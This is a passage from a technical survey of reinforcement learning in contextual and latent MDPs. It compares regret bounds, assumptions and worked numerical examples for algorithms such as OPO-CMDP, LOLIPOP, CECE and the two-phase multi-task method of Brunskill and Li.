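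Uniform-PAC rules out both the robot that settles early and the one that fails in a rare context, because each exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 infinitely often. However, UBEV's analysis covers only a single MDP. Merging visible contexts into the state would make UBEV's bound grow with the number of contexts.

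## How fast can an agent learn when each task is announced?

Seeing the context helps an agent only if earlier tasks provide information about the new one. If the contexts are unrelated and never repeat, the agent never improves. Levy, Cassel and colleagues (2023) note in *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* that regret may grow linearly with the number of tasks if there are more contexts than tasks and all contexts are equally likely.

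If the contexts are related, regret can grow with √K instead. The relationship is simple when the context only changes which actions are available, as in Chen and Zhang's setting, because all tasks then have the same transition probabilities. When transitions and rewards both vary, the designer must make an assumption about how they vary.

### Similar contexts, similar tasks

The weakest assumption about the form of this variation is smoothness. Modi and colleagues require that for any two contexts c and c′, and every state and action,

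Σ |P_c(s′ | s, a) − P_c′(s′ | s, a)| ≤ L_p × distance(c, c′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, and that the two rewards differ by at most L_r × distance(c, c′). The agent knows the distance measure and both constants.

The algorithm Cover-Rmax sorts contexts into groups so small that the tasks within a group are nearly identical, then learns one MDP per group. Within each group, it explores optimistically, as the algorithm in Kakade's proof does. The radius of a group can be at most the smaller of ε/(8H × L_p) and ε/(8L_r), where ε is the tolerated loss per step.

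These groups are small. For example, suppose a context consists of measurements between 0 and 1, and the distance between two contexts is the largest difference in any one measurement. If both constants are 1, each task has five steps and ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.0025, so a group spans 0.005 in each measurement. Covering all possible contexts then takes 200 groups with one measurement, 40,000 with two and 320 billion with five. The bound on the number of tasks with a loss above ε grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

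Modi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth by relying on smoothness alone. They place unrelated problems at contexts just far enough apart to satisfy the smoothness condition, so a learner has to solve each problem separately. The proof covers only tolerances below about 0.00002 per step when H = 5, so it shows how the difficulty grows as the tolerance shrinks, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many tasks a learner needs at a tolerance of 0.1.

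### Mixtures and other linear models

To escape the exponential growth, Modi and colleagues also studied tasks that are mixtures of d unknown base MDPs:

P_c(s′ | s, a) = c_1 × P_1(s′ | s, a) + … + c_d × P_d(s′ | s, a),

with rewards mixed in the same way. The context is the list of weights c_1 to c_d, which the agent sees. A patient might follow one pattern of response with weight 0.7 and another with weight 0.3. If a drug works with probability 0.9 under one pattern and 0.4 under the other, it works for this patient with probability 0.75. For a patient with the opposite weights, the probability is 0.55. From the success rates of these two kinds of patient, linear regression can recover the 0.9 and the 0.4, and with them the success rate for any other mixture. Experience thus carries over between patients who are very different.

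The algorithm for this case uses a regression method that returns "unknown" when the new context differs from earlier ones in a direction the data don't cover. Doubling d raises the algorithm's bound on the number of mistakes by at most a factor of 16, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the smoothness assumption, one extra measurement multiplied the number of groups by 200.

Few real contexts are lists of mixture weights. Modi and Tewari therefore allow other lists of d measurements and turn them into probabilities with a generalized linear model. In the standard example,

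P_c(s_i | s, a) = exp(w_i · c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · c).

Here w_i is a list of unknown weights for next state s_i, and w_i · c is the weighted sum of the measurements. Each state-action pair has its own weights. Even if an adversary chooses the contexts, regret is at most of order dH²|S|√(|A|K) for mixtures and dH²|S|³√(|A|K) for the exponential formula, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second bound also omits a factor that grows exponentially with the largest weighted sum and is about 150 if the sums can reach 5.

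Modi and Tewari also prove a lower bound of order H√(d|S||A|K) for both models. For mixtures, their upper bound is larger than this by a factor of H√(d|S|), which is about 19 with five steps, five base MDPs and three states. They suspect that closing this gap will be hard, because the refinements that closed it for a single MDP don't carry over easily.

Optimistic methods tend to explore too much in practice, so Modi and Tewari analyse a second algorithm that adds random noise, instead of a fixed bonus, to the estimated rewards. Its guarantee is worse by a factor of H^1.5 × √|S|. They also consider contexts such as a patient's genome, where perhaps only p of the d measurements matter. A suitable regression method could then reduce the factor d to √(pd). With 10 relevant measurements out of 10,000, the factor would fall from 10,000 to about 316. They know of no efficient method that does this.

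All these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot whose state includes continuous positions. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs*, replace |S| with the number d of features that describe a situation. They compare two ways for the context to enter:

P_c(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, c) · μ(s′) or P_c(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′, c).

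The designer supplies the features φ and the agent learns the weights μ. When the context affects the features, as in a recommendation system whose features describe the user, the number of tasks the agent needs to bring its average loss down to ε is about H⁴d³/ε² times the logarithm of the number of candidates for μ. Deng and colleagues point out that the rate for a well-known algorithm for a single linear MDP depends on H, d and ε in the same way.

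When the context affects the weights, the agent has to learn how they change from context to context. The bound is then larger by a factor of |A| × p_max/p_min, and its logarithmic term is squared. p_min and p_max are lower and upper limits on the probability of any state at any step, under any policy and in any context. The factor |A| arises because the agent picks some actions at random, which makes data from different contexts comparable.

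Qian and colleagues object that context-dependent features are a strong assumption when there are finitely many states. The usual feature list has one entry for each pair of state and action, with a 1 for the current pair and 0 elsewhere. Neither that list nor μ(s′) depends on the context, so every context would have the same transitions. Longer lists avoid this problem but increase the number of features, d, and the bound grows with the cube of d. For example, a mixture of five base MDPs with three states and two actions needs 30 features.

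### Any class of functions

The most general results let the designer supply a set F of candidate reward functions and a set P of candidate transition functions, all of which take the context as an input. The realizability assumption is that the true functions are among these candidates. After each task, a regression oracle picks the candidates that best fit the data so far. For rewards it minimises the sum of squared errors, and for transitions it usually maximises the likelihood of the observed next states.

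The regret bounds depend on the number of candidates only through log(|F||P|), because each informative observation rules out a fraction of the remaining candidates. This logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of weights for linear functions, to |C| for unrelated contexts, and to the number of groups that Cover-Rmax would need for smooth functions. The measure of flexibility in Levy and Mansour's sample-complexity bounds scales the same way in the first two cases.

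The oracle's guarantee bounds the total squared error of the current estimate over all past tasks, averaged over contexts from D, by a multiple of H × log|F|, up to further logarithms. The average squared error per past task therefore falls roughly as 1/k after k tasks. But the guarantee covers only the places the agent's policies reached, so the agent still has to explore.

Three of the four main algorithms guide exploration by estimating how many times the agent's past policies would have visited state s and chosen action a if every past task had had the new context. If this count is low, the agent adds a bonus that makes the state-action pair more attractive. The count depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and the algorithms differ in how they estimate it.

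In *Optimism in Face of a Context*, Levy and Mansour introduce RM-UCDD and assume minimum reachability, which means that in every context, every policy reaches every state with probability at least p_min. The agent can then count how often its past policies would have chosen a given action in a given state, and multiply by p_min. The assumption fails in the two-room building, where a robot that always goes left never reaches the right room. When the assumption holds, the bound contains the factor 1/p_min, which is at least 1,000 if some policy reaches a state in only one task in 1,000.

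Levy and Mansour also sketch a way to remove this assumption. The agent calculates as if each step had a small probability ρ of leading to a random state. This guarantees a minimum reachability of ρ/|S| but makes the model slightly wrong. With the best choice of ρ, regret grows as K^(3/4). For a million tasks, K^(3/4) is about 32,000, whereas √K is 1,000.

E-UC3RL, the algorithm of Levy and colleagues, estimates the count with the transition model the agent had at the time of each past task. These models can change a lot from one task to the next, so the proof limits how often new data can differ greatly from the agent's predictions. The limit is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations where, for each situation, two candidate models can agree on all the earlier ones but disagree on that one. For linear functions, it is close to the number of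 weights.

For other classes, the eluder dimension can be far larger than the logarithm of the class size. Suppose exactly one of a million contexts is exceptional, and the class contains one candidate for each possible exception. The logarithm of the class size is only about 14. But after any number of ordinary contexts, the next one might still be the exception, so the eluder dimension is almost a million. The regret bound contains its square root, about 1,000. If contexts are drawn uniformly at random, though, the exception hardly matters, because it comes up in only one task in a million on average.

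LOLIPOP, from Qian and colleagues, needs neither assumption. It divides the tasks into long periods, and each period into H segments, one for each step of a task. In a segment, the agent prepares at most |S||A| + 1 policies for the current context: the one that looks best and, for each state-action pair, one that reaches the pair often without losing much reward. It then picks one at random, with a lower probability for policies that look worse. When planning these policies, it ignores transitions it could reach only rarely or by giving up much reward, since its estimates for them are unreliable and they can affect the total reward only slightly.

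*Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* introduced OPO-CMDP in February 2026. This algorithm also assumes only realizability and access to the oracle. The table omits constants and all logarithms except Λ = log(|F||P|/δ).

| Algorithm | Further assumption | Regret bound | Calls to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-UCDD | Every policy reaches every state with probability p_min or more | (H + 1/p_min) × H × √(\|S\|³\|A\|KΛ) | Order K |
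| E-UC3RL | Eluder dimension of P is at most d_E | H³ × √(d_E\|S\|\|A\|KΛ) | Order K |
| LOLIPOP | None | √(H⁷\|S\|⁴\|A\|³KΛ) | Order H × log log K, if K is known in advance |
| OPO-CMDP | None | H⁴ × √(\|S\|\|A\|KΛ) | Order K |

The powers of H in the last two rows are not directly comparable, partly because Qian and colleagues cap the total reward of a task at 1, rather than the reward of each step. The analysis of OPO-CMDP also gives each step its own set of states, so a five-step task in a three-room building has about 15 states in that notation and three in LOLIPOP's. A rough conversion multiplies LOLIPOP's bound by H to account for the larger rewards and replaces |S| with H|S| in OPO-CMDP's bound. Both bounds then contain H^4.5, but OPO-CMDP's is smaller by a factor of |S|^1.5 × |A|, which is about 10 for three rooms and two actions and 10,000 for 100 states and ten actions.

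LOLIPOP calls the oracle only a few times per step of the horizon, even over a million tasks, which matters if each call means training a large model. Qian and colleagues also show that it can explore without seeing rewards. After about H⁷|S|⁴|A|³Λ/ε² tasks, it has a model accurate enough to evaluate policies for any reward function specified later.

### OPO-CMDP step by step

OPO-CMDP tries to keep losses low. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability in every state and context. Before each new task, the algorithm does the following.

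1. It fits the loss function and the transition function to the data from all past tasks.
2. It observes the new context c. It then goes through the past rounds in order and reconstructs, for each round k, the policy π_k that it would have used in context c.
3. For each round, it estimates how often the earlier policies would have visited each pair of state and action in context c:

   N_k(s, a) = Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} q(s, a | π_i, P̂_k),

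   where q is the probability that policy π_i reaches s and chooses a, calculated with P̂_k, the transition estimate from round k.
4. It lowers the estimated loss of each pair by a bonus, which is large where this count is small:

   bonus = min{ 1, (β/2)/(1 + N_k(s, a)) }.

   A similar bonus, multiplied by 2H, allows for errors in the transition estimate.
5. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the expected total loss Q_k(s, a) of choosing a in s and then following π_k. It updates the policy by exponential weights:

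   π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) × exp(−η × Q_k(s, a)).

After the last update, the agent carries out the resulting policy in the task.

If β = 20, a pair with an expected count of 9 gets the full bonus of 1, one with a count of 99 gets 0.1, and one with a count of 999 gets 0.01. To illustrate the update, suppose two actions start with equal probability and have expected losses of 2 and 3, and η is 0.1. The better action's probability rises to 0.525 after one update, 0.73 after ten and 0.993 after fifty. The proof uses a much smaller η, about 0.0002 for a million tasks with two actions and five steps, so the policy changes slowly.

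The count can be high even for a context that the agent has never met. It is still useful because the oracle's guarantee is an average over D, so the estimates may be wrong in a given context where the count is high, but not in many such contexts at once. The proof bounds the bonuses in each context and then takes the average. Where the transition estimate is good and the true count is large enough, the estimated count is at least about a sixth of the true one. Contexts with poor estimates are rare enough that the averaged bound still holds. This argument replaces the eluder dimension, and it works because OPO-CMDP evaluates all past policies with one recent transition estimate instead of a different, older one for each.

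The √K comes from balancing two terms in the same proof. If we ignore powers of H, the bonuses add at most about β|S||A| to the total regret, up to logarithms, and errors in the estimates add about KΛ/β. A larger β increases the bonus term but reduces the error term, because larger bonuses cover more of the error. The sum is smallest when β is about √(KΛ/(|S||A|)), which gives a regret of order √(|S||A|KΛ).

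OPO-CMDP's update is simple, but before each task the algorithm repeats it for every past round, and each round needs a new evaluation of all earlier policies. A direct implementation would perform about K³/6 of these evaluations over K tasks, or 170 billion for 10,000 tasks. LOLIPOP's computation per task, apart from the oracle, grows only with powers of log K. The paper presents OPO-CMDP as simpler and computationally superior to LOLIPOP, but lists removing the repeated evaluations as an open problem.

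Policy optimization, which improves a policy in small steps, is popular in robotics and in training language models from human feedback, and that popularity motivated OPO-CMDP. But the theorem doesn't apply to those systems, because they don't compute hypothetical visit counts or bonuses of this kind.

### A million contexts

The benefit of a function class is that Λ replaces |C| in the regret bound. Suppose that there are a million contexts and that Λ is 100, which still allows about 10^43 pairs of candidate functions. An agent that merges the context into the state has a regret bound of order √(H³|S||A||C|K), which contains a factor of √1,000,000 = 1,000. The bound for OPO-CMDP contains √100 = 10 instead. If the bounds were otherwise the same, OPO-CMDP would have a regret bound 100 times smaller and would need 10,000 times fewer tasks to reach the same average regret.

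But the bound for merging contains H^1.5 and the bound for OPO-CMDP contains H⁴, so OPO-CMDP's advantage is a factor of 100/H^2.5, or only about 1.8 for five steps. With 15 states and two actions, the merged bound first becomes informative after about 150 million tasks, and OPO-CMDP's after about 47 million. For tasks of seven or more steps, the merged bound is smaller. With a billion contexts, the function class keeps its advantage up to about 25 steps.

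These calculations ignore constants and minor logarithms, and they compare guarantees rather than actual performance. An agent that can generalise would probably outperform one that starts afresh in each of a million contexts long before either guarantee becomes informative. Reducing the exponent of H still matters, because the exponent determines whether the theorem improves on the simple approach.

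### The lower bound

Levy and Mansour prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which regret is at least of order

√(KH|S||A| × log|G| / log|A|).

G is the set of candidate reward functions for a single state. The bound holds even if the agent knows the transition probabilities and they are the same in every context.

The proof builds a task out of many one-step problems. At each step the agent is in one of M states, and each state is a separate contextual bandit problem, so nothing it learns in one state helps in another. The agent meets each problem about K/M times. A known result for contextual bandits gives a regret of at least √(|A| × (K/M) × log|G|/log|A|) on each problem. There are about M × H problems, and |S| is about the same number, so adding up the regrets gives the formula.

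The analysis of OPO-CMDP describes its upper bound as optimal except for a factor of H^3.5, which seems too generous. If every state has its own function from G, then log|F| = |S| × log|G|. The factor |S| in the lower bound is then already part of log|F|, and the lower bound becomes √(KH|A| × log|F|/log|A|). OPO-CMDP's upper bound has an additional |S| under the root, so when both are written in terms of log|F|, they also differ by a factor of √|S|. Levy and Mansour listed |S| among the open gaps in their own results.

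With five steps and 15 states, H^3.5 × √|S| is about 1,080. The number of tasks needed for a given average regret grows with the square of the bound, so the bounds leave that number uncertain by a factor of more than a million. Better algorithms might lower the upper bound, and the lower bound could rise because it doesn't yet account for the difficulty of learning transitions that vary with the context.

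Having to learn the transitions could slow the agent considerably. In Levy and Mansour's results, which assume minimum reachability, the upper bound is H|S| times larger when the transitions are unknown and depend on the context than when they are known, if the two function classes are of similar size. For the same five steps and 15 states, this is a factor of 75.

### Realizability and the oracle

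Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even one-step problems with random contexts need function approximation for non-trivial regret. Realizability is a strong version because it requires one candidate to be exactly right in every context, state and action, which nobody can confirm from a finite amount of data.

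A designer can make realizability more plausible by adding candidates, and the regret bound grows slowly as their number increases. Squaring the number of candidates doubles Λ and raises the bound by 41 per cent. This favours large, flexible classes, as long as the oracle can still search them.

If every candidate is slightly wrong, the regret bounds in these analyses grow linearly with the number of rounds. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) examines contextual bandits in which the best candidate has a squared error of up to B. In the proof, replacing the true reward function with that candidate adds up to 2√B per round to the regret bound. With B = 0.0001, an error of 0.01 in the predicted reward, this adds up to 200 over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. The √K guarantee is informative only until this linear term dominates. Other methods are more fragile. Modi and colleagues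 warn that when no linear function is exactly right, the kind of regression they use for mixtures can need exponentially many samples in the number of measurements.

Assuming an oracle is reasonable for linear functions, because least squares has an exact formula. In principle, an oracle can check every candidate, but no computer can check 10^43 of them. Training a neural network usually finds a good fit, but the theorems assume the oracle finds the best one. Levy and colleagues argue that offline oracles at least match how practical deep reinforcement learning works, since both fit a function to a stored data set.

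An oracle can also satisfy its formal definition and still be useless. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) considers one-step problems with adversarial contexts and an online oracle, which must return a function each round before seeing the outcome. The paper constructs an oracle whose measured error is zero because each function it returns is exactly right for the current context, but the function is uninformative about later contexts. If feedback arrives one round late, any learner that relies on this oracle has linear regret, so the theory needs a further condition on the oracle. The example doesn't apply directly to offline oracles and random contexts, but it is a reason to check what an oracle's error measures before relying on it.

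### Feedback instead of rewards

All the algorithms above observe a reward or loss at every step. A chatbot often gets only a reaction at the end of a conversation, such as a thumbs-up or a follow-up question, and users react differently to answers of the same quality. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The agent sees the context, which doesn't affect the transitions, and a hidden reward of 0 or 1 arises at the last step.

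The agent first finds the final states it can reach often enough to study. It then chooses its last action at random in those states and learns to infer the action from the context, the state and the user's reaction. Suppose that one of four actions succeeds with probability 0.8 and the others always fail. The action must have been the good one if it succeeded, but after a failure the good action has a probability of 6 per cent and each of the others 31 per cent. A reaction from which the agent can infer the action with high confidence therefore indicates success.

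This works only because few of the actions succeed. If three of the four actions succeeded, the reaction that singled out one action would indicate failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that a randomly chosen action succeeds less than half the time, and they add a condition on how much the best action stands out. Final states in which all actions are equally good are an exception, and the designer has to supply their value. For a chatbot stuck in useless replies, that value could be 0.

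Under these conditions, and with realizability for both the rewards and the meaning of the reactions, regret grows with K^(3/4). Levy and Mansour obtained the same rate without minimum reachability, but here the agent never sees a reward. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem and real booking data, and report that it learned users' individual objectives effectively.

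## How much is lost when the agent is not told which task it faces?

An agent that isn't told its context has to identify the current task and learn what the possible tasks are. In the two-room building, the robot that guessed and corrected itself knew that exactly one room gave a reward, so it only had to find out which. It received 1 unit less reward per task than the informed robot. An agent that doesn't know the building can lose much more. It has to sort its past experience by context to learn what each kind of task is like, but it needs some idea of what each kind is like before it can do the sorting.

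### Sorting past tasks into groups

Hallak and colleagues proposed CECE (cluster, explore, classify, exploit). The agent receives its tasks in batches. Before each batch, it sorts its records of all earlier tasks into |C| clusters and estimates one MDP from each cluster. It then explores each new task for E steps, picks the estimated MDP that best fits what it saw, and follows the best policy for that MDP until the task ends.

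They analysed a deliberately simple version, in which the agent explores by choosing actions at random. Their regret bound assumes that every context makes up at least a share β of the earlier tasks, and that the agent spends at least a share α of each task on every combination of state and action. It also assumes that for every state and action, the transition probabilities of any two contexts differ by at least Δ, added up over all next states. If n is the number of earlier tasks, the regret per task is at most the sum of these errors, ignoring constants:

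| Source of the loss | Bound per task | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the new task to the wrong MDP | H\|C\| × exp(\|S\| − EΔ²/4) | More exploration steps |
| Exploring, and then using an imprecise MDP | E + H²\|C\|\|S\|³\|A\| × exp(\|S\| − αHΔ²) | Fewer exploration steps, longer tasks |
| Sorting earlier tasks into the wrong clusters | H\|C\|\|S\|\|A\| × exp(\|S\| − αβHnΔ²) | More earlier tasks |

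An exponential in the table becomes small only when the term subtracted in its exponent is larger than the number of states. With 100 states, the agent has to explore for more than 400 steps in every task if Δ = 1, and for more than 10,000 if Δ = 0.2.

Only the sorting error disappears as the agent completes more tasks. The E exploration steps recur in every task, which keeps regret against an informed comparator linear. The estimated MDPs don't become more precise with experience either. Hallak and colleagues explain that when tasks have limited length, some records will always look by chance as if they came from another context, and these outliers can distort the clusters however many records there are. They suggest a clustering method less sensitive to outliers.

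A separate simulation tested the clustering on 100 tasks, with 5 equally likely contexts, 100 states and 2 actions. The agent chose actions at random, and k-means, a standard clustering method, grouped the tasks. Clustering failed completely when tasks were shorter than about 4,000 steps, and succeeded almost always at 8,000. Adding tasks improved the clusters only when the tasks were long. In 8,000 steps, the agent tries each of the 200 combinations of state and action about 40 times on average, which gives only a rough estimate of the probabilities of 100 next states. The clustering apparently works because it can combine 200 of these estimates. The bound is more pessimistic, because its imprecision term starts to shrink only above 20,000 steps, even if Δ is 1 and α is 1/200, the largest value it can have here.

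A test of the full scheme used 20 contexts, 100 states, 4 actions and 100 tasks of 2,000 steps, with 30 per cent of each task spent on exploration. The average reward rose with the number and length of the tasks and fell with the number of contexts. A task of 2,000 steps allows only about five tries of each action in each state, so the clusters may have been poor.

Better exploration could shorten the identification phase, but Hallak and colleagues said that how best to explore was an open question. If the agent always chooses the action that best distinguishes two contexts in its current state, it may end up in a region where both contexts behave alike.

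### Learning the tasks first and recognising them later

Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more complete guarantee for the same problem. They had in mind a tutoring system that teaches one student after another, where each student belongs to one of a few unknown types. They assume the following:

- Contexts are independent random draws, and each has a probability of at least p_min.
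- The agent knows an upper limit on the number of contexts.
- Any two contexts differ by more than a known gap Δ in the transition probabilities and mean reward of at least one state and action.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in d steps on average, and it knows d.
- Every task lasts for at least about d|S||A|/Δ² steps, up to logarithms.

The gap condition is weaker than the one in Hallak and colleagues' analysis, which requires two contexts to differ in every state and for every action. But the agent must be able to reach the states where the contexts differ, so Brunskill and Li need d, which they call their major assumption.

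In the first phase, the agent learns each task from scratch and then groups the tasks whose estimated MDPs are close. This phase has to be long enough for every context to appear, which takes (1/p_min) × ln(|C|/δ) tasks. With three equally likely contexts and δ = 0.05, that is 13 tasks. If the rarest of the three comes up in 1 per cent of tasks, the number rises to 410. An agent that can't assume a minimum probability has to keep checking for new kinds of task indefinitely.

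In the second phase, the agent starts each task with the estimated MDPs as candidates. After every step, it compares how well the candidates predicted the result and discards a candidate once another has predicted clearly better. The agent doesn't need to explore a state and action further if all remaining candidates make the same predictions for them. When only one candidate is left, the agent can use all the data from earlier tasks of that type.

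The saving is in the number of visits to states and actions that the agent doesn't yet know well enough, which determines the bound on its mistakes. An agent that learns each task separately makes up to about |S||A| × u such visits per task, where u depends on the tolerance ε and the discount factor but not on the number of states and actions, apart from the number of possible next states. In the second phase, the figure is

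|C| × u + d|C|²/Δ².

The number of contexts replaces the number of states and actions. The second term accounts for identifying the task. It contains |C|² because each pair of candidates may differ in a different place. It doesn't grow as ε shrinks, because the agent can tell the candidates apart using estimates much too rough to act on.

For example, with 25 states, 4 actions, 3 contexts and 150 tasks, separate learning gives 15,000u. The two-phase method gives about 1,600u for the first 13 tasks and completing the three models, and 411u for the other 137 tasks. If we ignore constants and what identification adds, the total is about 13 per cent of that for separate learning.

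The method also avoids negative transfer, where misleading experience from earlier tasks makes an agent perform worse than if it had started afresh. It still treats a state-action pair as known after enough visits in the current task, so its worst-case guarantee for each task is the same as for single-task learning, up to logarithmic factors.

Brunskill and Li tested the two-phase method on a 5-by-5 grid, with 150 tasks of 3,000 steps each. The contexts differed only in their rewards, mainly in which corner gave a high reward. An earlier Bayesian method did well from the start but hardly improved, and the MDPs it learned appeared to be mixtures of the real ones. The two-phase method collected less reward at first but overtook the Bayesian method, and its total over all the tasks was significantly higher.

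### Why short tasks can be so hard

Both methods need tasks long enough for the agent to try every action in every state several times. Kwon and colleagues asked what happens without this condition. They proved that for some sets of MDPs, finding a policy within ε of the best uninformed agent takes at least about

(|S||A|/|C|)^|C| / ε²

tasks. For 100 states, 4 actions and 2 contexts, this is 40,000/ε². For 20 contexts, as in the test of the full CECE scheme, it is about 10^26/ε².

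The proof relies on a hidden sequence of actions. Suppose a machine has three equally likely contexts, and the agent presses one of ten buttons at each of three steps. In context 1, the machine shuts down at the first wrong button, and three right buttons in a row earn a reward of 1. In contexts 2 and 3, it never gives a reward, and the buttons affect when it shuts down in a way that offsets their effect in context 1. Across the three contexts, the machine therefore shuts down at the first step in a third of tasks, and at the second step in half of the rest, whatever the agent presses. A wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue about which button was wrong. The agent has to search through 1,000 sequences, and even the right one earns the reward in only a third of tasks. With ten contexts and ten steps, there are ten billion sequences.

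This loss is due entirely to learning, because the comparator doesn't know the context either but does know the sequence. The bound is exponential only in the number of contexts, so it doesn't rule out efficient learning when there are few contexts, even if the tasks are long.

### Conditions that make learning feasible

The machine becomes easy to learn if the agent is told the context after each task. For example, if the context was 1 and the machine shut down at the second step, the agent knows that the first button was right and the second was wrong. With this feedback, it needs at most 28 tasks in context 1 to find the whole sequence.

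More generally, Kwon and colleagues proved that with contexts revealed afterwards, regret against the best uninformed agent is at most of order H|S|√(|C||A|HK). The agent keeps separate statistics for each context and adds a bonus for what it has rarely tried, as optimistic algorithms for a single MDP do. Zhou (2026), in *Across the Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Model Spectrum*, a doctoral dissertation, gives a sharper bound for tasks with a total reward of at most 1:

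√(V|C||S||A|bK) + |C||S|²|A|,

up to logarithms. Here V is the largest variance in total reward that any policy can produce, and b is the largest number of states that can follow a given state and action. Zhou also proves a lower bound of order √(V|C||S||A|K), so the factor √|C| is unavoidable. An agent that sees the context beforehand and learns each context separately has the same factor in its bound. Hearing the context late therefore doesn't slow learning much, although it does lower the reward that even a perfect agent can earn. Both results assume that the agent can plan well once it has a model, which is itself a hard problem when the context is hidden.

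If the context is never revealed, the agent can try to infer it at the end of each task. Kwon and colleagues show that this gives the same order of regret as when the context is revealed, under two conditions. The outcomes of every state and action must differ by at least Δ between any two contexts, and the agent must start with a roughly correct model of each context. Tasks must then last on the order of 1/Δ⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants too, that is 16 steps for Δ = 0.5 and 10,000 for Δ = 0.1. The required length hardly depends on the number of states.

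In a simulation with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps per task, an agent that started with a good model and inferred the contexts did as well as one that was told them afterwards. When the inferring agent started with a random model, it settled on a wrong model and a poor policy.

To get a good initial model, the agent can first learn to predict the results of short sequences of actions, without assigning them to contexts, and then group these predictions. This works only if short sequences are enough to distinguish the contexts and the agent already has a way to reach every state in every context. It also takes a lot of data. In a small example with 3 contexts, 7 states and 2 actions, Kwon and colleagues used a million tasks of 4 steps for the predictions and 5,000 tasks of 20 steps for the grouping. The method still failed when Δ was below 0.2.

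### A weak hint at the start

An agent may also get an unreliable hint before it acts, such as roughly which area a robot's destination is in. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2024) measures the strength of such hints with a number α between 0 and 1. At 0 the hints may reveal nothing, and at 1 they identify the context. If a sign in the two-room building names the right room with probability 0.6, α is 0.2. A robot that tries the named room first then earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 on average, compared with 4 without the sign.

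Even weak hints remove the need for exponentially many tasks, because they help the agent to sort its experience. But regret against the best agent that uses the hints is at least of order

min{ |A|^(k|C|) × √K, (|A|/α²)^(1/3) × K^(2/3) },

where k is a constant and the formula omits some other factors. Unless the number of tasks is itself exponential in the number of contexts, regret therefore grows with K^(2/3), rather than √K, in the worst case.

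The reason is that the agent may have to learn in one kind of task what it needs in another. In the proof, the hint is sometimes useless, and the agent then does best with a secret sequence of actions like the one for the machine. In the other tasks, the hint points to an action that probably gives a high reward immediately. But the agent can get useful evidence about the secret sequence only in those other tasks, because the hint makes some contexts slightly more likely than others. To collect this evidence, it has to give up the immediate reward.

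The agent needs about |A|/(α²ε²) such experiments to find a sequence whose advantage is ε, and it loses a fixed amount of reward in each one. If it doesn't find the sequence, it loses about ε per task, or εK in all. The two losses are equal when ε = (|A|/(α²K))^(1/3), and each is then (|A|/α²)^(1/3) × K^(2/3). If the comparator ignores the hints, the agent doesn't face this tradeoff, and regret grows with √K.

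Kwon and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the K^(2/3) rate. It first explores without using the hints to choose its actions, then follows the best policy for the model it has learned. The number of exploratory tasks is proportional to |C|⁸/α⁶, a factor of about 6 billion for five contexts and α = 0.2. The algorithm shows that learning doesn't have to take exponential time, but its guarantee has little practical use.

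The average reward in the table is for an agent that already knows how the two-room building works. The regret is relative to an agent that already knows how a general problem works.

| What the agent hears about the context | Best average reward in the building | Regret while it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The context, before each task | 5 | Order √(\|C\|K) |
| A hint that is right 60 per cent of the time | 4.2 | Order K^(2/3) in the worst case |
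| The context, after each task | 4 | Order √(\|C\|K) |
| Nothing | 4 | Learning may take exponentially many tasks in \|C\| |

### What knowing the task distribution is worth

An agent that has practised on many tasks knows something about D when it meets a new task. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines how much this helps. The agent first practises on tasks drawn from D, then gets N attempts at one new task without being told which it is. Regret is measured against the best policy for that task.

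Practice can't replace these attempts. Ye and colleagues show that when tasks require opposite actions, any fixed policy may lose at least half of the possible reward on average. The robot that always goes left in the two-room building is a simple example.

They also prove that for some families of tasks, even perfect knowledge of D reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 as N grows without limit. They suspect that the true factor could be arbitrarily close to 1, where 1 means no benefit. D contains a fixed amount of information about the new task, while the agent's own attempts keep adding more. For example, suppose that regret after n observations is √n, and that knowing D is worth 100 observations. Over 200 attempts, knowing D then reduces regret from 14.1 to √300 − √100 = 7.3, or by nearly half. Over 10,000 attempts, it reduces regret only from 100 to 90.5.

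For a fixed N, the benefit of practice can be much larger. Ye and colleagues' algorithm uses the practice tasks to build a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost every task from D, and records how much reward each policy should earn. In the new task, the agent tries the policy with the highest expected reward and discards it if the actual reward differs too much from the expected one. Regret is at most of order √(mN) + m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the smallest number of tasks whose total probability under D is at least 1 − 1/√N. Without practice, the usual bound is √(|S||A|HN).

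With 5 possible tasks, 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per attempt, practice makes the main term of the bound 20 times smaller. Ye and colleagues limit the total reward per attempt to 1, so the agent can't lose more than 100 over 100 attempts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the usual bound is about 447, which is too large to guarantee anything, while the bound with practice is about 27.

The two results are compatible partly because one is about the limit and the other is about a fixed number of attempts. The agent also has different information in each. In the theorem about the limit, the agent without D lacks only the probabilities and can still use an algorithm designed for that family of tasks. In the other result, the agent also learns from practice which few tasks to expect. If D is spread evenly over a huge number of tasks, the list of tasks to expect becomes so long that practice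 no longer helps.

An agent in a contextual MDP usually gets only one attempt at each task before the context changes. Knowledge of D should help most then, provided the agent can adapt during that attempt.

### Memory in place of explicit models

In practice, designers usually let a neural network learn how to adapt. The network keeps a memory of the current task, and the policy chooses each action from the current state and this memory. Designers train the memory and the policy together to maximize reward, so the agent doesn't need separate clustering and classification steps.

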